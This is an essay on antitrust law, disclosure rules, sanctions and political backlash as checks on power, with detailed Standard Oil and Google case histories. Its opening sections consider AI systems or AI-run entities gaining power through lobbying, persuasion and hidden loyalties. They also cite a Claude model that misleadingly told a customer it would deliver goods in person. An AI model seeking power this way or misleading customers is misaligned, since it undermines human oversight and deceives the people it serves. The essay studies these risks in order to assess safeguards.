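# Antitrust, disclosure rules and political backlash as checks on power gained by ordinary means, and whether they would work against AI

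## Ordinary routes to power and the rules that limit them

People and companies gain most of their power by ordinary means, such as trading, investing, buying rivals, lobbying officials, funding election campaigns and persuading the public. They do most of this in the open, though a court may later find that some of it broke the law. Democracies have checks on power gained this way. A check is any law, institution or public reaction that can stop, shrink or redirect an actor whose power is growing. Competition law is the best known, and others include disclosure rules, economic sanctions and elections.

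Antitrust law, disclosure rules and political backlash all developed in response to people and the firms they run. An AI system trained on human behaviour might seek power as people do, through business, lobbying and persuasion, and so might a company with a very large workforce of AI systems. Either could act faster and on a larger scale than a human organisation, so it is unclear whether the same checks would limit them.

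There is some reason to expect AI systems to seek power in the ways people do. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, most of them human, and that later training selects and refines one, the assistant. If they are right, an assistant that wanted influence would probably draw on what people do to get it. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, are unsure how complete their account is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that, whatever a system's character, resources and open options help with almost any goal, even running a company's supply chain efficiently, so a capable system may gather them without "wanting" power in any human sense.

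### Three kinds of actor

The most familiar actor is a person or small group who uses AI to gain power. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that large undertakings have always needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders are restrained by having to persuade that many people that the work is at least acceptable. AI workers would remove this restraint, "effectively turning capital into labor", as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) puts it. The same group could also run a separate lobbying effort for each member of Congress, offering money and AI help for the next campaign, though 80,000 Hours concedes that nobody yet knows how well this would work. This actor is the easiest for the law to deal with because somebody gives the orders.

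A different problem arises when an AI system acts for an owner who barely supervises it. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. No harm came of it, but anyone who believed the message would have expected a person to arrive. Attribution means tying an act to the person or entity that the law can hold responsible. Here that is the owner, who may honestly not know what the system did.

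The most speculative actor is an AI-run entity with no effective human control. An AI-run entity is a company or similar body in which AI systems make the day-to-day decisions, whoever legally owns it. If the owner supervises it closely, it is just a highly automated firm, but otherwise there may be nobody who could change what it does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that an AI system with goals of its own would still depend on human industry for energy and hardware, and that strong persuasion could help it steer politics towards more data centres and less regulation. This dependence on people is why checks on ordinary means matter here, since buying, hiring and persuading leave behind contracts, payments and witnesses.

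The three can look alike from outside. 80,000 Hours describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to work as intended while serving one person's ends. A regulator might see a badly supervised system when an executive is in fact using it to carry out a plan. Lawyers and enforcers need an actor to be legible, meaning that they and the public can identify who owns it, who controls it and what it does.

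### How market power becomes political power

The worry that private wealth threatens self-government is much older than AI. Louis Brandeis, the lawyer and later Supreme Court justice whom American antimonopolists still quote, held that the country could have democracy or great wealth in a few hands, but not both. Erik Peinert, a political scientist who studies antitrust, describes one way that wealth becomes political power. A big company with many lines of business deals with many parts of government, and it can play parties, agencies and levels of government off against one another.

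In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, the economist Luigi Zingales (2017) explains why the process reinforces itself. Firms seldom hand over cash, but they can hold out the prospect of a good job later, which is worth more the surer it is that the firm will still be dominant by then. Market power therefore increases a firm's ability to influence politics. It also increases the need to do so, because a firm with monopoly profits has more to lose from politicians who might take them away. Political favour then keeps competitors out and raises profits, which gives the firm still more to spend and to protect. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that ruled Florence.

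His starkest example is the East India Company, founded in 1600 with a 15-year trading monopoly. When Parliament chartered a competitor, East India stockholders bought enough shares in the new company to force a merger. The merged company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million, and the Treasury granted the monopoly again. The company used more lobbying and bribes to keep its last monopoly, on tea, until 1833.

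Modern influence is harder to see. Citicorp, a bank, and Travelers, an insurer, agreed to merge in 1998, when the law still prohibited such mergers. The then Treasury secretary pressed his fellow Democrats to change the law. He left office in July 1999, the day after the House passed its version of the bill by 343 votes to 86, and by October he had a job at the merged company at $15 million a year. This sequence doesn't prove there was a bargain, but records of lobbying expenses would not have shown one. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, about 0.02 per cent of its $80 billion in revenue. Zingales reads sums this small as a sign that large firms get their way without paying much. They could equally be a sign that lobbying achieves little, but he cites Thomas Lambert's finding that regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to open enforcement actions against banks that lobbied.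 That finding is suggestive, though banks that lobby may differ from the rest in other ways.

Economically powerful groups may gain political influence without lobbying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that politicians may favour such groups simply to keep their own constituencies prosperous. 80,000 Hours describes an extreme case in which AI companies pay most of a government's taxes, so the government no longer has a selfish reason to look after everyone else.

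Many economists and lawyers reject the idea that size is a danger in itself. The Department of Justice made their case in a 2008 report on monopolies, which it withdrew in May 2009. It argued that competition necessarily produces losers as well as winners, that the risk of losing drives firms to cut costs and invent things, and that punishing firms for winning would weaken that incentive. NetChoice, a technology trade group with an interest in the matter, gives the example of a carmaker with more than three quarters of the market for pickup trucks, which breaks no law unless it uses that position to harm consumers. Zingales agrees with much of this. He accepts temporary market power won by innovation, and he wants business to keep a voice in politics, because a state that faces no strong defenders of property may take too much. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) still faults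 him for missing the possibility that governments come to control corporations. That seems a little unfair, since he warns of expropriation by strong states, but the danger is real. Peinert himself argues that large American companies, though effective at ordinary lobbying, gave way quickly when the second Trump administration put pressure on them, because every contract and pending case gave it leverage.

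Much of the dispute is about whether competition law should treat political influence as a harm. US federal law currently does not. Peinert's example is Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, which the authorities could not oppose because it did not harm competition, regardless of its effect on his political influence.

### The four checks

Competition law in the United States rests on three federal statutes, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice enforce. Section 1 of the oldest, the Sherman Act of 1890, outlaws agreements in restraint of trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, but they allow no defence for a few arrangements among competitors, such as fixing prices, dividing markets or rigging bids. A violation requires an agreement between at least two persons with the legal capacity to conspire with one another, according to *Merger Antitrust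 Law* (Collins, 2024), a set of course notes from Georgetown University. A company that sets its prices alone therefore cannot break section 1, however high those prices are. Presumably a thousand AI systems inside one company could not break it among themselves either, since in law they are not separate persons.

Section 2 prohibits a single firm from monopolising a market, which means gaining or keeping monopoly power by exclusionary conduct. Courts first ask whether the firm has monopoly power, a lasting ability to raise prices or exclude competitors. The FTC notes that they seldom find it when a firm has less than 50 per cent of sales in a market, and that some courts have required much more. Then they ask how the firm got or kept its position. The monopoly is legal if it came from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Microsoft failed this part of the test because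 it had put its own browser into every copy of Windows that it sold to computer makers and had made rival browsers technically difficult to use. To settle the case, it agreed to stop certain practices. This was a conduct remedy, which changes what a company may do, rather than a structural remedy, such as a breakup or a forced sale, which changes what the company owns.

Merger review is meant to work earlier. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The word "may" means the government need not wait for the damage, and the Department of Justice describes the law's purpose as stopping anticompetitive tendencies "in their incipiency". Since 1976 the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act has required companies to report large deals in advance and wait before closing them. The deal-size threshold rose to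 $133.9 million on 17 February 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *FTC Announces HSR Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026 Transactions*. Advance notice helps the agencies avoid having to separate firms that have already merged, which the FTC calls the "unscrambling of the eggs". However, Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* reports official concern that companies may arrange "acquihires", deals to take over another company's staff, to avoid reporting.

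The design of the statutes leaves a larger gap. A company that grew by using AI systems and making better products, without buying other companies, colluding or excluding competitors, would break none of these rules at any size. The penalties were also designed for human offenders. A Sherman Act crime carries a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation, or more if the gains or losses were larger, and up to ten years in prison for an individual. But prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for intentional and clear violations, and an owner who never read what an AI system wrote to a competitor could at least argue that they didn't intend a violation.

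Disclosure rules are less restrictive, since they require reports on political money but do not cap it. Federal law requires lobbyists to register and report their clients and spending, and campaign committees to report their donors. Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, must also report their donors. These reports work only if journalists, rivals or voters read them and react, and the Citigroup episode suggests how much influence falls outside them. A reported donor may also be a company whose beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, is not named in the filing.

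Sanctions can take effect much faster. A government puts a person, company or state body on a list, freezes whatever property it can reach and prohibits its own citizens and banks from dealing with the target. In the United States, the Treasury can do this without first winning a trial. American sanctions often reach far beyond the country's borders because banks everywhere want access to the dollar. However, the government must be able to name a target, and freezing property puts pressure on that target only if someone behind it wants the property back.

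Political backlash can limit an actor's power without a statute or a proven offence. Voters, local officials, workers and customers can turn against an actor because they dislike what it is becoming. American business faced such a backlash after the Gilded Age, the decades of fast industrial growth in the late nineteenth century. Campaign spending had peaked in that period relative to the size of the economy. Congress banned direct corporate contributions to federal candidates in 1907, strengthened competition law in 1914, and separated commercial from investment banking in 1933. According to Zingales, it took about four decades of reform to restore the balance. 80,000 Hours is pessimistic, but it expects voters, the press and civil society to fight hard for the power they have, "if they are able to tell what's going on".

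### Four steps and four questions

That condition applies to every check. Somebody must notice the conduct or the growth and attribute it to a person or entity that the law or the public can hold responsible. A body with authority must then decide to act, and somebody must enforce the decision so that behaviour changes. If any of these steps fails, the actor keeps its power.

Regulators reviewing a merger can learn with little effort what is planned and who is planning it, because the companies file their own plans under their own names. In other settings, harmful conduct can go unnoticed for decades. In Zingales's account, the chemical company DuPont delayed liability for contaminating the water near its West Virginia factory by more than 30 years, largely by using trade secret law to hide information. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a similar worry about AI developers, whose most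 capable systems may be used inside the company for some time before outsiders hear of them. Persuasion is harder to hide because, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out, some people resist it, and each failed attempt may reveal part of the plan.

Decisions can also be overturned or abandoned, even when noticing and attributing pose no difficulty. After the financial crisis the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, wrote a rule to let large shareholders nominate company directors. The Business Roundtable, a lobby of chief executives, sued and won because the commission had not properly analyzed the rule's costs and benefits. The commission could have done the analysis and tried again, but it dropped the rule.

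To compare checks as different as a court case and a local election, it helps to put the same questions to each:

- Trigger: what set the check off?
- Target: whom did enforcers or voters have to identify?
- Lag: how long did it take from the conduct or growth that called for a check until the check changed behaviour?
- Power left standing: what could the actor still do afterwards?

The last two belong together, because some kinds of power become harder to undo over time. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines what could make governments lose their ability to restrain AI development, and rates each cause by how easily they could reverse it. He rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible and society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. A late check might therefore curb the lobbying but leave the dependence in place. Lags of decades are not unusual, even when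 everyone can identify the actor. Standard Oil, for example, was founded in 1870, and the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911.

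## Standard Oil, 1870–1911

John D. Rockefeller and his partners incorporated the Standard Oil Company in Ohio in 1870, with $1 million in capital. The company refined crude oil into kerosene for lamps, and its share of the American refining market grew from about 4 per cent to more than 90 per cent by 1879. The Supreme Court did not order a breakup until May 1911. For the company's first twenty years there was no national antitrust law, and when a state enforced its own law, Rockefeller's lawyers moved the business into a new legal form.

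### Cheap freight and purchased rivals

Cleveland's refiners needed railways to reach customers in the East, so a refiner who paid less for freight had a large advantage. In 1868 the Lake Shore Railroad offered Rockefeller's firm 42 cents a barrel, 71 per cent below its listed rate, if the firm shipped at least 60 carloads a day and handled the loading itself. Smaller refiners called this unfair because they didn't have enough oil to qualify. But large, steady loads save a railway money, so a volume discount isn't obviously an abuse. Montague's *The Rise and Progress of the Standard Oil Company*, an early history, found signs of "inevitable development" in the company's growth.

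The South Improvement Company, a scheme that Rockefeller joined in 1872, was much harder to defend. Railways would have given its members a rebate on their own oil and a payment, called a drawback, on oil their competitors shipped. When the plan became public, rivals persuaded the Pennsylvania legislature to revoke the company's charter before any oil had moved under the scheme. No later check on Rockefeller worked as quickly, but it came too late for Cleveland, where he had already persuaded most refiners to sell to him for cash or stock. Chief Justice Edward White's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey et al. v. The United States* (1911) reports the government's claim that the group had acquired all but three or four of the city's 35 or 40 refineries by 1872.

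Standard Oil then bought refineries in New York, Pennsylvania and elsewhere, and took control of the pipelines that supplied them. Outsiders had trouble tracking these purchases because some refineries kept the names of their former owners. In 1879 a committee of the New York legislature asked John Archbold, the president of the Acme Oil Company, about his connection with Standard Oil. He denied that Acme had one, but then admitted that he was a Standard Oil director. Perhaps a dozen people inside Standard Oil knew the full extent of its holdings.

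In January 1882 the stockholders of forty companies signed an agreement that put the companies under one management. They handed their shares to nine trustees, including Rockefeller and his brother William, and received certificates entitling them to part of the combined profits. Some states forbade their corporations to own shares in companies based elsewhere, but the trustees were not a corporation, so they could hold shares in companies from every state and had no charter that a state could revoke. Other industries copied the arrangement, which is why Americans call their competition law "antitrust".

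### Farmers, oilmen and the law of 1890

Kerosene buyers had little reason to complain, at least early on, because the price had fallen from 58 to 26 cents between 1865 and 1870. The people hurt were independent oil producers, refiners who couldn't get freight rates as low as Rockefeller's, and farmers, who had their own quarrel with the railways.

The farmers organised first, through the Grange, a society founded in 1867 that began with lectures and cooperative buying. In the early 1870s its members and their allies got legislatures in Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin to limit what railways or grain warehouses could charge. But in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate rates on journeys across state lines, and Congress set up a federal railway commission the following year. Some merchants with no tie to the oil business had pressed for the New York hearings at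 which Archbold testified.

By 1890 the anger had spread well beyond the groups that had lost money. White wrote that the main cause of the Sherman Act was the "vast accumulation of wealth in the hands of corporations and individuals", along with a widespread belief that its owners would use it to oppress people. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who also sat on the 1911 case, remembered a general fear of "another kind of slavery", in which a few holders of capital would control all the country's business. Only one member of Congress voted against the bill. Representative William Mason, who supported it, conceded that trusts had made products cheaper, but said even oil at one cent a barrel would not make up for the honest businesses they had destroyed.

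Mason's argument supports that of the historian Naomi Lamoreaux, who argues in *The Problem of Bigness* (2019) that Americans have always feared the political and economic dangers of big companies, not just high prices. In her view, the difficulty after Standard Oil's rise was to protect society from those dangers without punishing firms that had grown by innovating. The Sherman Act gave little guidance on how to do this, since Congress had not defined "restraint of trade" or "monopolize".

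For about a decade federal lawyers made little use of the act against industrial trusts. They used it instead against railway agreements and, in 1894, against the leaders of the Pullman railway strike, a use the farmers had not wanted. The greatest obstacle was the *E.C. Knight* case of 1895, in which the government challenged a company that had bought nearly all of the country's sugar refining. The Supreme Court held that refining sugar was manufacturing, which was for the states to regulate, and that the purchases did not directly restrain interstate commerce. The same reasoning seemed to protect oil refiners. Richard Olney, attorney general from 1893 to 1895, also had a low opinion of the law, and the Justice Department had no staff devoted to it. The act was therefore little used partly for lack of will, and a president who cared could have tested it again sooner.

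Political pressure didn't produce such a president during the 1890s. The People's Party, which grew out of farmers' organisations in the South and West, won more than a million votes in the 1892 presidential election on a programme that included public ownership of the railways. In 1896 it backed the Democratic candidate, William Jennings Bryan, who lost, and the party soon faded. The Progressives who followed were a looser movement of reformers, many of them middle-class city people, who worked inside both main parties. They gained an ally when Theodore Roosevelt became president in 1901. In 1903 Congress created a Bureau of Corporations to investigate big companies and a faster court procedure for antitrust cases. In 1907 it banned corporate campaign gifts.

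### Ohio's victory and the move to New Jersey

Ohio took Standard Oil to court before the federal government did. In 1890 its attorney general, David Watson, brought a *quo warranto* case against Standard Oil of Ohio, a proceeding in which a state challenges a corporation's legal right to act as it does. He won on 2 March 1892, when the Ohio Supreme Court declared the trust agreement void because the Ohio company had no right to join it and because the agreement created an unlawful monopoly.

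The trust controlled 84 companies by then. The trustees announced that they were dissolving it, transferred their stock in 64 of the companies to the other 20, and continued to run the 20. The government later alleged in a complaint that the trustees and their families and associates owned nearly all the stock of those 20, so the same people still controlled all the companies. Federal lawyers called the dissolution a sham. The Supreme Court used milder language, referring to "tardiness or reluctance" in obeying the Ohio court.

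Five years passed before another Ohio attorney general, Frank Monnett, asked the court to find the company in contempt. He also tried to revoke the charter of a pipeline company the group owned. By then New Jersey had changed its law to let a company hold shares in others anywhere in the country. In January 1899 Rockefeller and his associates rewrote the charter of Standard Oil of New Jersey, raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million, and exchanged $97.25 million of its new stock for the shares of the other companies. A single New Jersey holding company now owned what the trustees had held, and the state's government did not want to break it up.

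Ohio had identified the right people and won in court, yet the combination lasted another 19 years because a state could punish only the companies it had chartered, and the owners could choose which state that was. Tarbell complained in *The History of the Standard Oil Company* that New Jersey required the company to report each year only its name, registered office, agent, the character of its business and a few other particulars.

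### Reporters and investigators

Ida Tarbell was a journalist whose father's independent oil business had failed in the struggle with Rockefeller. The editors at *McClure's Magazine* wanted to explain the trusts through the history of one, and they chose Standard Oil because it was the first. The magazine published her account in 19 parts between November 1902 and October 1904. She drew on long interviews with Henry Rogers, a senior Standard Oil executive, and the articles contributed to public attacks on the company.

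In February 1905, four months after the last instalment, the House of Representatives passed a resolution calling for an investigation of the oil industry. The timing suggests that the articles had some influence, but it is hard to say how much, since many people were already angry. Roosevelt told Congress in his *Special Message on the Oil Industry* that the Bureau of Corporations had gone further than the resolution required. Its investigators examined railway freight charges and found that the railways favoured Standard Oil in almost every part of the country, through secret rates or published ones drawn up to suit the company's refineries.

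The Justice Department sued Standard Oil in November 1906, and the U.S. Bureau of Corporations published more evidence while the case was pending. The first part of the bureau's *Report of Commissioner of Corporations* (1907) appeared in May and covered the company's position in the industry. *The Oil Trust Violates Law* (1907), a newspaper article in the Black Virginia archive, reported that the commissioner found that "less than a dozen men" controlled the industry and had made enormous profits. The second part, published in August, dealt with prices. *The Oil Trust*, a press report of that month in the Papers Past archive, summarised the charge that the company made Americans pay more than foreign buyers to keep its dominance abroad, which, if true, gave American kerosene buyers grounds for complaint.

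### The federal case and the rule of reason

The government sued seven men, including both Rockefellers, and 71 companies and partnerships. It could now challenge the holding company itself, because in 1904 the Supreme Court had ruled against Northern Securities, a company formed to hold the stock of two competing railways. Even under the faster procedure, the case took four and a half years. An examiner spent 21 months collecting evidence, and the printed record ran to about 12,000 pages. A federal court in Missouri ordered the breakup in November 1909. The Supreme Court heard the appeal in March 1910, ordered a second hearing for the following January, and ruled on 15 May 1911.

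Standard Oil's lawyers argued that the exchange of shares in 1899 had combined nothing that was separate before, because the same stockholders had owned all the companies for decades. They also pointed out that most of the important purchases were made before the Sherman Act of 1890. The judges in Missouri partly accepted the second point and treated what happened before the Act only as evidence of purpose. But they held that putting all the stock into the New Jersey company in 1899 was itself an illegal combination. The owners had made that move under pressure from Ohio, and it gave federal lawyers a violation recent enough to prove.

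The U.S. Supreme Court agreed. White reasoned that joining so many companies under one owner raised a presumption that the owners meant to dominate the industry by something other than normal growth. He found that their conduct removed any doubt, because they had driven out competitors, taken over the means of transport, and divided the country into sales districts, each assigned to a single Standard company. The defence pointed out that the group produced very little crude oil, but White answered that control of refining inevitably gave it substantial power over crude as well.

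White also settled what the act prohibits. Section 1 condemns "every contract" in restraint of trade, and in 1897 the Court had ruled against a railway agreement without considering whether it was reasonable. But nearly any business contract limits somebody's trade a little. White concluded that Congress must have meant judges to use the common law standard, under which only an unreasonable or "undue" restraint was illegal. Under this standard, known as the rule of reason, a court looks at an agreement's nature, purpose and effects, especially higher prices, lower output and worse quality, the harms people had long associated with monopoly.

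Harlan supported the breakup but thought White had rewritten the statute, since Congress had banned all restraints and the Court had already declined to add the word "unreasonable". White maintained that the earlier cases had used reason all along, which is hard to reconcile with their wording, and he limited them where they conflicted with his reading. Lamoreaux views the result more favorably. In the EconoFact interview *Are Past Antitrust Approaches Appropriate Today* (2024), she explains that people of Roosevelt's day separated "good" trusts from "bad" ones by how ruthlessly they behaved. She says the early antitrust regime likewise policed how large firms treated competitors and let them keep what they had gained by innovation.

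The act did not ban monopoly as such, and White thought the omission was deliberate. His reading depended on the assumption that free competition would inevitably prevent monopoly as long as nobody made unlawful contracts and the government granted no special privileges. He might have been right about oil, but his reading left lawfully won monopolies outside the act.

### What the breakup changed

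The Court ordered Standard Oil broken up because an order that only banned future misconduct would have left the illegal combination in place. The Missouri judges had given the companies thirty days to separate and had barred them from interstate trade until they did. White extended the deadline to at least six months. He also removed the trading ban, because the country had come to depend on Standard Oil and a sudden stop in petroleum supplies might injure the public.

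Histories give the number of successors as 34 or 39. The U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Supplemental Decree* (1911) doesn't state a total, but its lists suggest where both numbers come from. Its main table of shareholdings has 38 companies, or 39 with the New Jersey parent, but six of the 38 were gas companies that the court had cleared. The order to separate applied to 37 firms. One of these no longer existed and three are not in the decree's tables of shareholdings, which leaves 33 subsidiaries, or 34 companies with the parent. The lower number is probably the better count of what the judgment separated.

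Standard Oil had been losing market share long before its breakup in 1911. It had about 90 per cent of refining capacity in 1880 and between 60 and 65 per cent in 1911. One estimate gives it 91 per cent of refining in 1904 and another gives it 70 per cent of the market in 1906. These estimates were probably measuring different things, but the overall decline is clear enough. Drillers had found large new fields in Texas and California, and Standard controlled only 10 per cent of production on the Gulf Coast and 29 per cent in California. Gulf, Texaco and Shell had built complete oil businesses of their own, and Standard faced at least 147 competing refining companies.

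On these figures, Standard Oil no longer had a complete monopoly by the time of the judgment, because competitors had already taken part of its market. It is less clear that competition alone would have ended its dominance, since after thirty years of losing share the company still had well over half of the country's refining capacity. Legal pressure may also have contributed to the decline. After about 1900, when it had already faced the Ohio cases, Standard Oil stopped selling at a loss to force rivals out, though nobody can show that the cases were the reason. An essay from the Hoover Institution counts the familiar story of Roosevelt breaking up the trusts among the "historical myths" of today's antitrust revival. His government brought the suit, but he had been out of office for two years when the judgment came.

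The breakup made Standard Oil's owners richer. The decree let the parent company distribute its shares in the subsidiaries to its own stockholders in proportion to their holdings. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of the stock, most of the new shares roughly doubled in value, and he became the richest man in the world. The Sherman Act carried criminal penalties, but the maximum fine was $5,000, and Standard Oil had paid $548 million in dividends between 1882 and 1906. In 1890 people had feared the concentration of great wealth in a few hands, and the breakup did nothing to reduce that concentration.

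The breakup did divide control of the business, though slowly at first. The parent could no longer vote the subsidiaries' shares or direct their managers. But the same few families still owned most of the stock, so the new companies had little reason to compete with one another. Harlan also worried that White's opinion invited them to make agreements that stopped short of an "undue" restraint. Over time they became separate businesses. Chesebrough, the maker of Vaseline, lost its guaranteed supply of raw material. Standard Oil of New Jersey and Standard Oil of New York each bought into a different Texas producer. In Asia the New Jersey company had oil and refineries but no sales network, while the New York company had outlets but no nearby supply. They did not combine these operations until 1933, when they formed a joint venture. The two companies, by then called Exxon and Mobil, merged in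 1999, after regulators made them agree to sell nearly 2,500 filling stations.

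## Google's search and advertising cases, 2020–2026

The Department of Justice has won two monopolisation cases against Google, one over its search engine and the other over the software that places advertisements on other companies' websites. It asked for a breakup after each win, and each time the judge refused. An appeals court had reversed a breakup order against Microsoft in 2001, and in November 2025 the FTC lost its attempt to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta.

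| | Microsoft | Google search | Google advertising | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suit | May 1998 | October 2020 | January 2023 | December 2020 |
| Ruling on liability | April 2000, partly upheld June 2001 | August 2024 | April 2025 | Meta won, November 2025 |
| Remedy | Breakup order of June 2000 reversed; conduct remedy, November 2002 | Conduct remedy, September 2025 | Conduct remedy, September 2026 | None |
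| Late November 2026 | Closed | Both sides appealing | Final judgment not yet signed | FTC appealing |

### Proving a monopoly in search

A court must decide which products compete with a firm's own before it can call the firm a monopolist. Courts usually ask whether a small but lasting price rise would drive so many buyers to another product that the rise would be unprofitable. If it would, the two products belong in the same market. People don't pay to search the web, so Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the search case in Washington, relied mostly on how people use search engines and how the industry regards them. Google argued that it also competes with sites such as Amazon and Expedia, where many shoppers and travellers begin their searches. Mehta responded that each of those sites handles a narrow range of questions, while a general search engine takes almost any question and directs users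 to the rest of the web.

Judge Mehta's market definitions decided part of the case. He found that Google had no monopoly over search advertising as a whole, which includes the ads beside Amazon's product listings, but that it did have one over the text ads that appear with general search results.

The next step was to prove monopoly power. Mehta's opinion put Google's share of American searches at 89.2 per cent in 2020, and at 94.9 per cent on mobile devices. A large share proves little if newcomers can easily take it away, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* notes that the court also relied on significant barriers to entry. A new search engine needs billions of dollars, a recognised name and many queries to learn from. The finding was also supported by a 2020 internal study in which Google concluded that it could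 make its results significantly worse without losing search revenue.

None of this was illegal in itself. Google broke the law through its contracts with Apple, Samsung, mobile carriers and browser makers such as Mozilla, which made Google the default search engine. According to the Department of Justice, the contracts covered billions of phones and computers, and many barred partners from preinstalling a rival search engine. Google paid its partners more than $26 billion in 2021, and Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2022. The conduct was easy to trace to Google because the company had signed the contracts in its own name.

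Google argued that its partners chose the best product. Mehta agreed that it was the best, but found that most people never change a default and that the contracts covered about half of all American searches. Rivals lost the queries they needed to improve, while Google earned more from ads and could pay more for the next contract. Exclusive contracts aren't automatically illegal, even for a monopolist, so the government had to show that these harmed competition. Google then tried to show that the benefits outweighed the harm, but it did not persuade Mehta.

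The government did not have to prove that Google would have lost its monopoly without the contracts. In the Microsoft appeal of 2001, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) held that conduct is illegal if it could reasonably be expected to contribute significantly to keeping a monopoly. The court reasoned that nobody can reconstruct how a market would have developed without the offence. This standard makes liability easier to prove, but it meant that Mehta could rule against Google in August 2024 without deciding how much of its dominance came from the contracts and how much from a good product. That question became decisive a year later, when he considered whether to break up the company.

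### The two advertising monopolies

When someone opens a newspaper's website, a program called a publisher ad server chooses an ad for each empty space. It can request bids from an ad exchange, which holds an auction among advertisers while the page loads. Google owns the leading ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), and the leading exchange, AdX. It got the ad server by buying DoubleClick in 2008, after the FTC reviewed and cleared the deal. AdX charges publishers 20 per cent of each sale, according to The Business Times' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor*.

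In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, who heard this case in Virginia, found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad servers and ad exchanges. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026) puts Google's share of the ad server market at 91 per cent. Google's main offence was tying the two products together. Publishers that wanted live bids from its exchange, AdX, had to use its ad server, DFP. Google had also once given AdX a "first look", the chance to bid on a space before other exchanges could, and a "last look", the chance to see the best rival price before making its own offer. The government failed to prove a third monopoly, in the networks that advertisers use to buy space.

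### Why both judges refused a breakup

After finding monopolisation, a court has to fit the remedy to the harm. The Department of Justice (2026) says that Brinkema accepted four aims: ending the monopolies, freeing the markets from Google's conduct, preventing a repeat, and denying the company what it had gained. She rejected Google's argument that ending a monopoly was not a proper aim. Under the Microsoft appeal ruling, however, a court that wants to end a monopoly by breaking up the company needs clearer proof than it needs for liability that the illegal conduct was a significant cause of the monopoly.

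Mehta decided in September 2025 that the government had not proved this. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, or to require a sale of its Android operating system if other remedies failed. He wrote that the plaintiffs "overreached" (opinion reprinted in part in Picker 2025, *Antitrust Fall 2025*). He thought Google had not used its ownership of Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints, so taking them away would not match the offence. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, as long as the deals are not exclusive. Apple, Mozilla and others depend on the money, and Mozilla might not survive without it.

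Mehta also saw generative AI as a reason for restraint. It had played little part in the 2023 liability trial, but much of the testimony at the 2025 remedies hearing was about it. He thought companies such as OpenAI had more money and better technology to challenge Google than almost any conventional search company in decades. He concluded that judges should be careful about redesigning a market like this when they cannot predict how it will develop.

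AI also led the judge to widen the order, because Google could use the same kind of contract to establish its AI products. He made the order cover the Gemini app and barred Google from forbidding partners to carry rival generative AI products. His confidence in the new competitors was a forecast. They had the means to compete, but they might not take many searches from Google, which is itself a leading AI developer and can promote Gemini to people who already use its search engine.

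The case for a sale was stronger in Brinkema's court, because AdX was itself one of the monopolies. The Department of Justice told her that competition in these markets was "a distant memory" and that only structural changes could restore it. In another filing, it said that Google, which still disputed her findings, deserved "no benefit of the doubt" about its future conduct.

On 2 September 2026, Judge Brinkema rejected a forced sale of AdX, a possible later sale of most of DFP, and a proposal to publish the code that picks the winning ad, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). Her reasons became public two weeks later. *Google Ad Tech Monopoly Remedies Requires Behavioral Changes With Oversight* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes her as calling a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed". She thought the Justice Department's request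 for a sale stemmed from distrust that Google would obey the court and "an unrealistic desire for certainty".

Some of her doubts were practical. During the trial she asked who could buy AdX, since an obvious candidate such as Microsoft would face an antitrust review of its own. The trade publication Digiday reports that she was also concerned that the market was changing too fast to predict three to five years ahead. A sale would almost certainly have to wait for an appeal, which could easily take that long. Google encouraged this concern by arguing that AI was already changing competition and that advertising was moving from the open web to streaming, apps and retailers' sites. Brinkema concluded in her opinion that giving rival ad servers access to live AdX bids would restore competition without a change of owner.

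### What the judges ordered instead

The search order prohibits exclusive contracts. Google may not require a company to place one of its apps in order to be paid for placing another, and no default deal may last more than a year. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors and let them show Google's results, so they can offer a decent service while they improve their own search engines. A technical committee oversees how the order is carried out.

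In advertising, Google must offer AdX and DFP under separate contracts. AdX must answer requests from rival ad servers on the same terms it gives DFP, and must connect to Prebid, open-source software that lets publishers collect bids from many exchanges. Publishers that switch ad servers will be able to take their data with them. Google may not bring back the first look or the last look. AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments* describes this as an easy promise, since Google had already stopped using both. A ban on Google's "unified pricing rules" may matter more, because those rules stopped publishers from setting different minimum prices for different buyers. An outside monitor with access to Google's source code will check compliance for six years, rather than the 15 the government wanted, though the court can extend that period.

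Google made some of these concessions before the judge ruled. The Department of Justice says that Google's executives kept offering new ones while testifying, and that the company later promised that its tool for advertisers would not discriminate in bidding. The department has an interest in presenting the outcome as a victory, but the threat of a breakup plausibly made Google agree to more than it otherwise would have.

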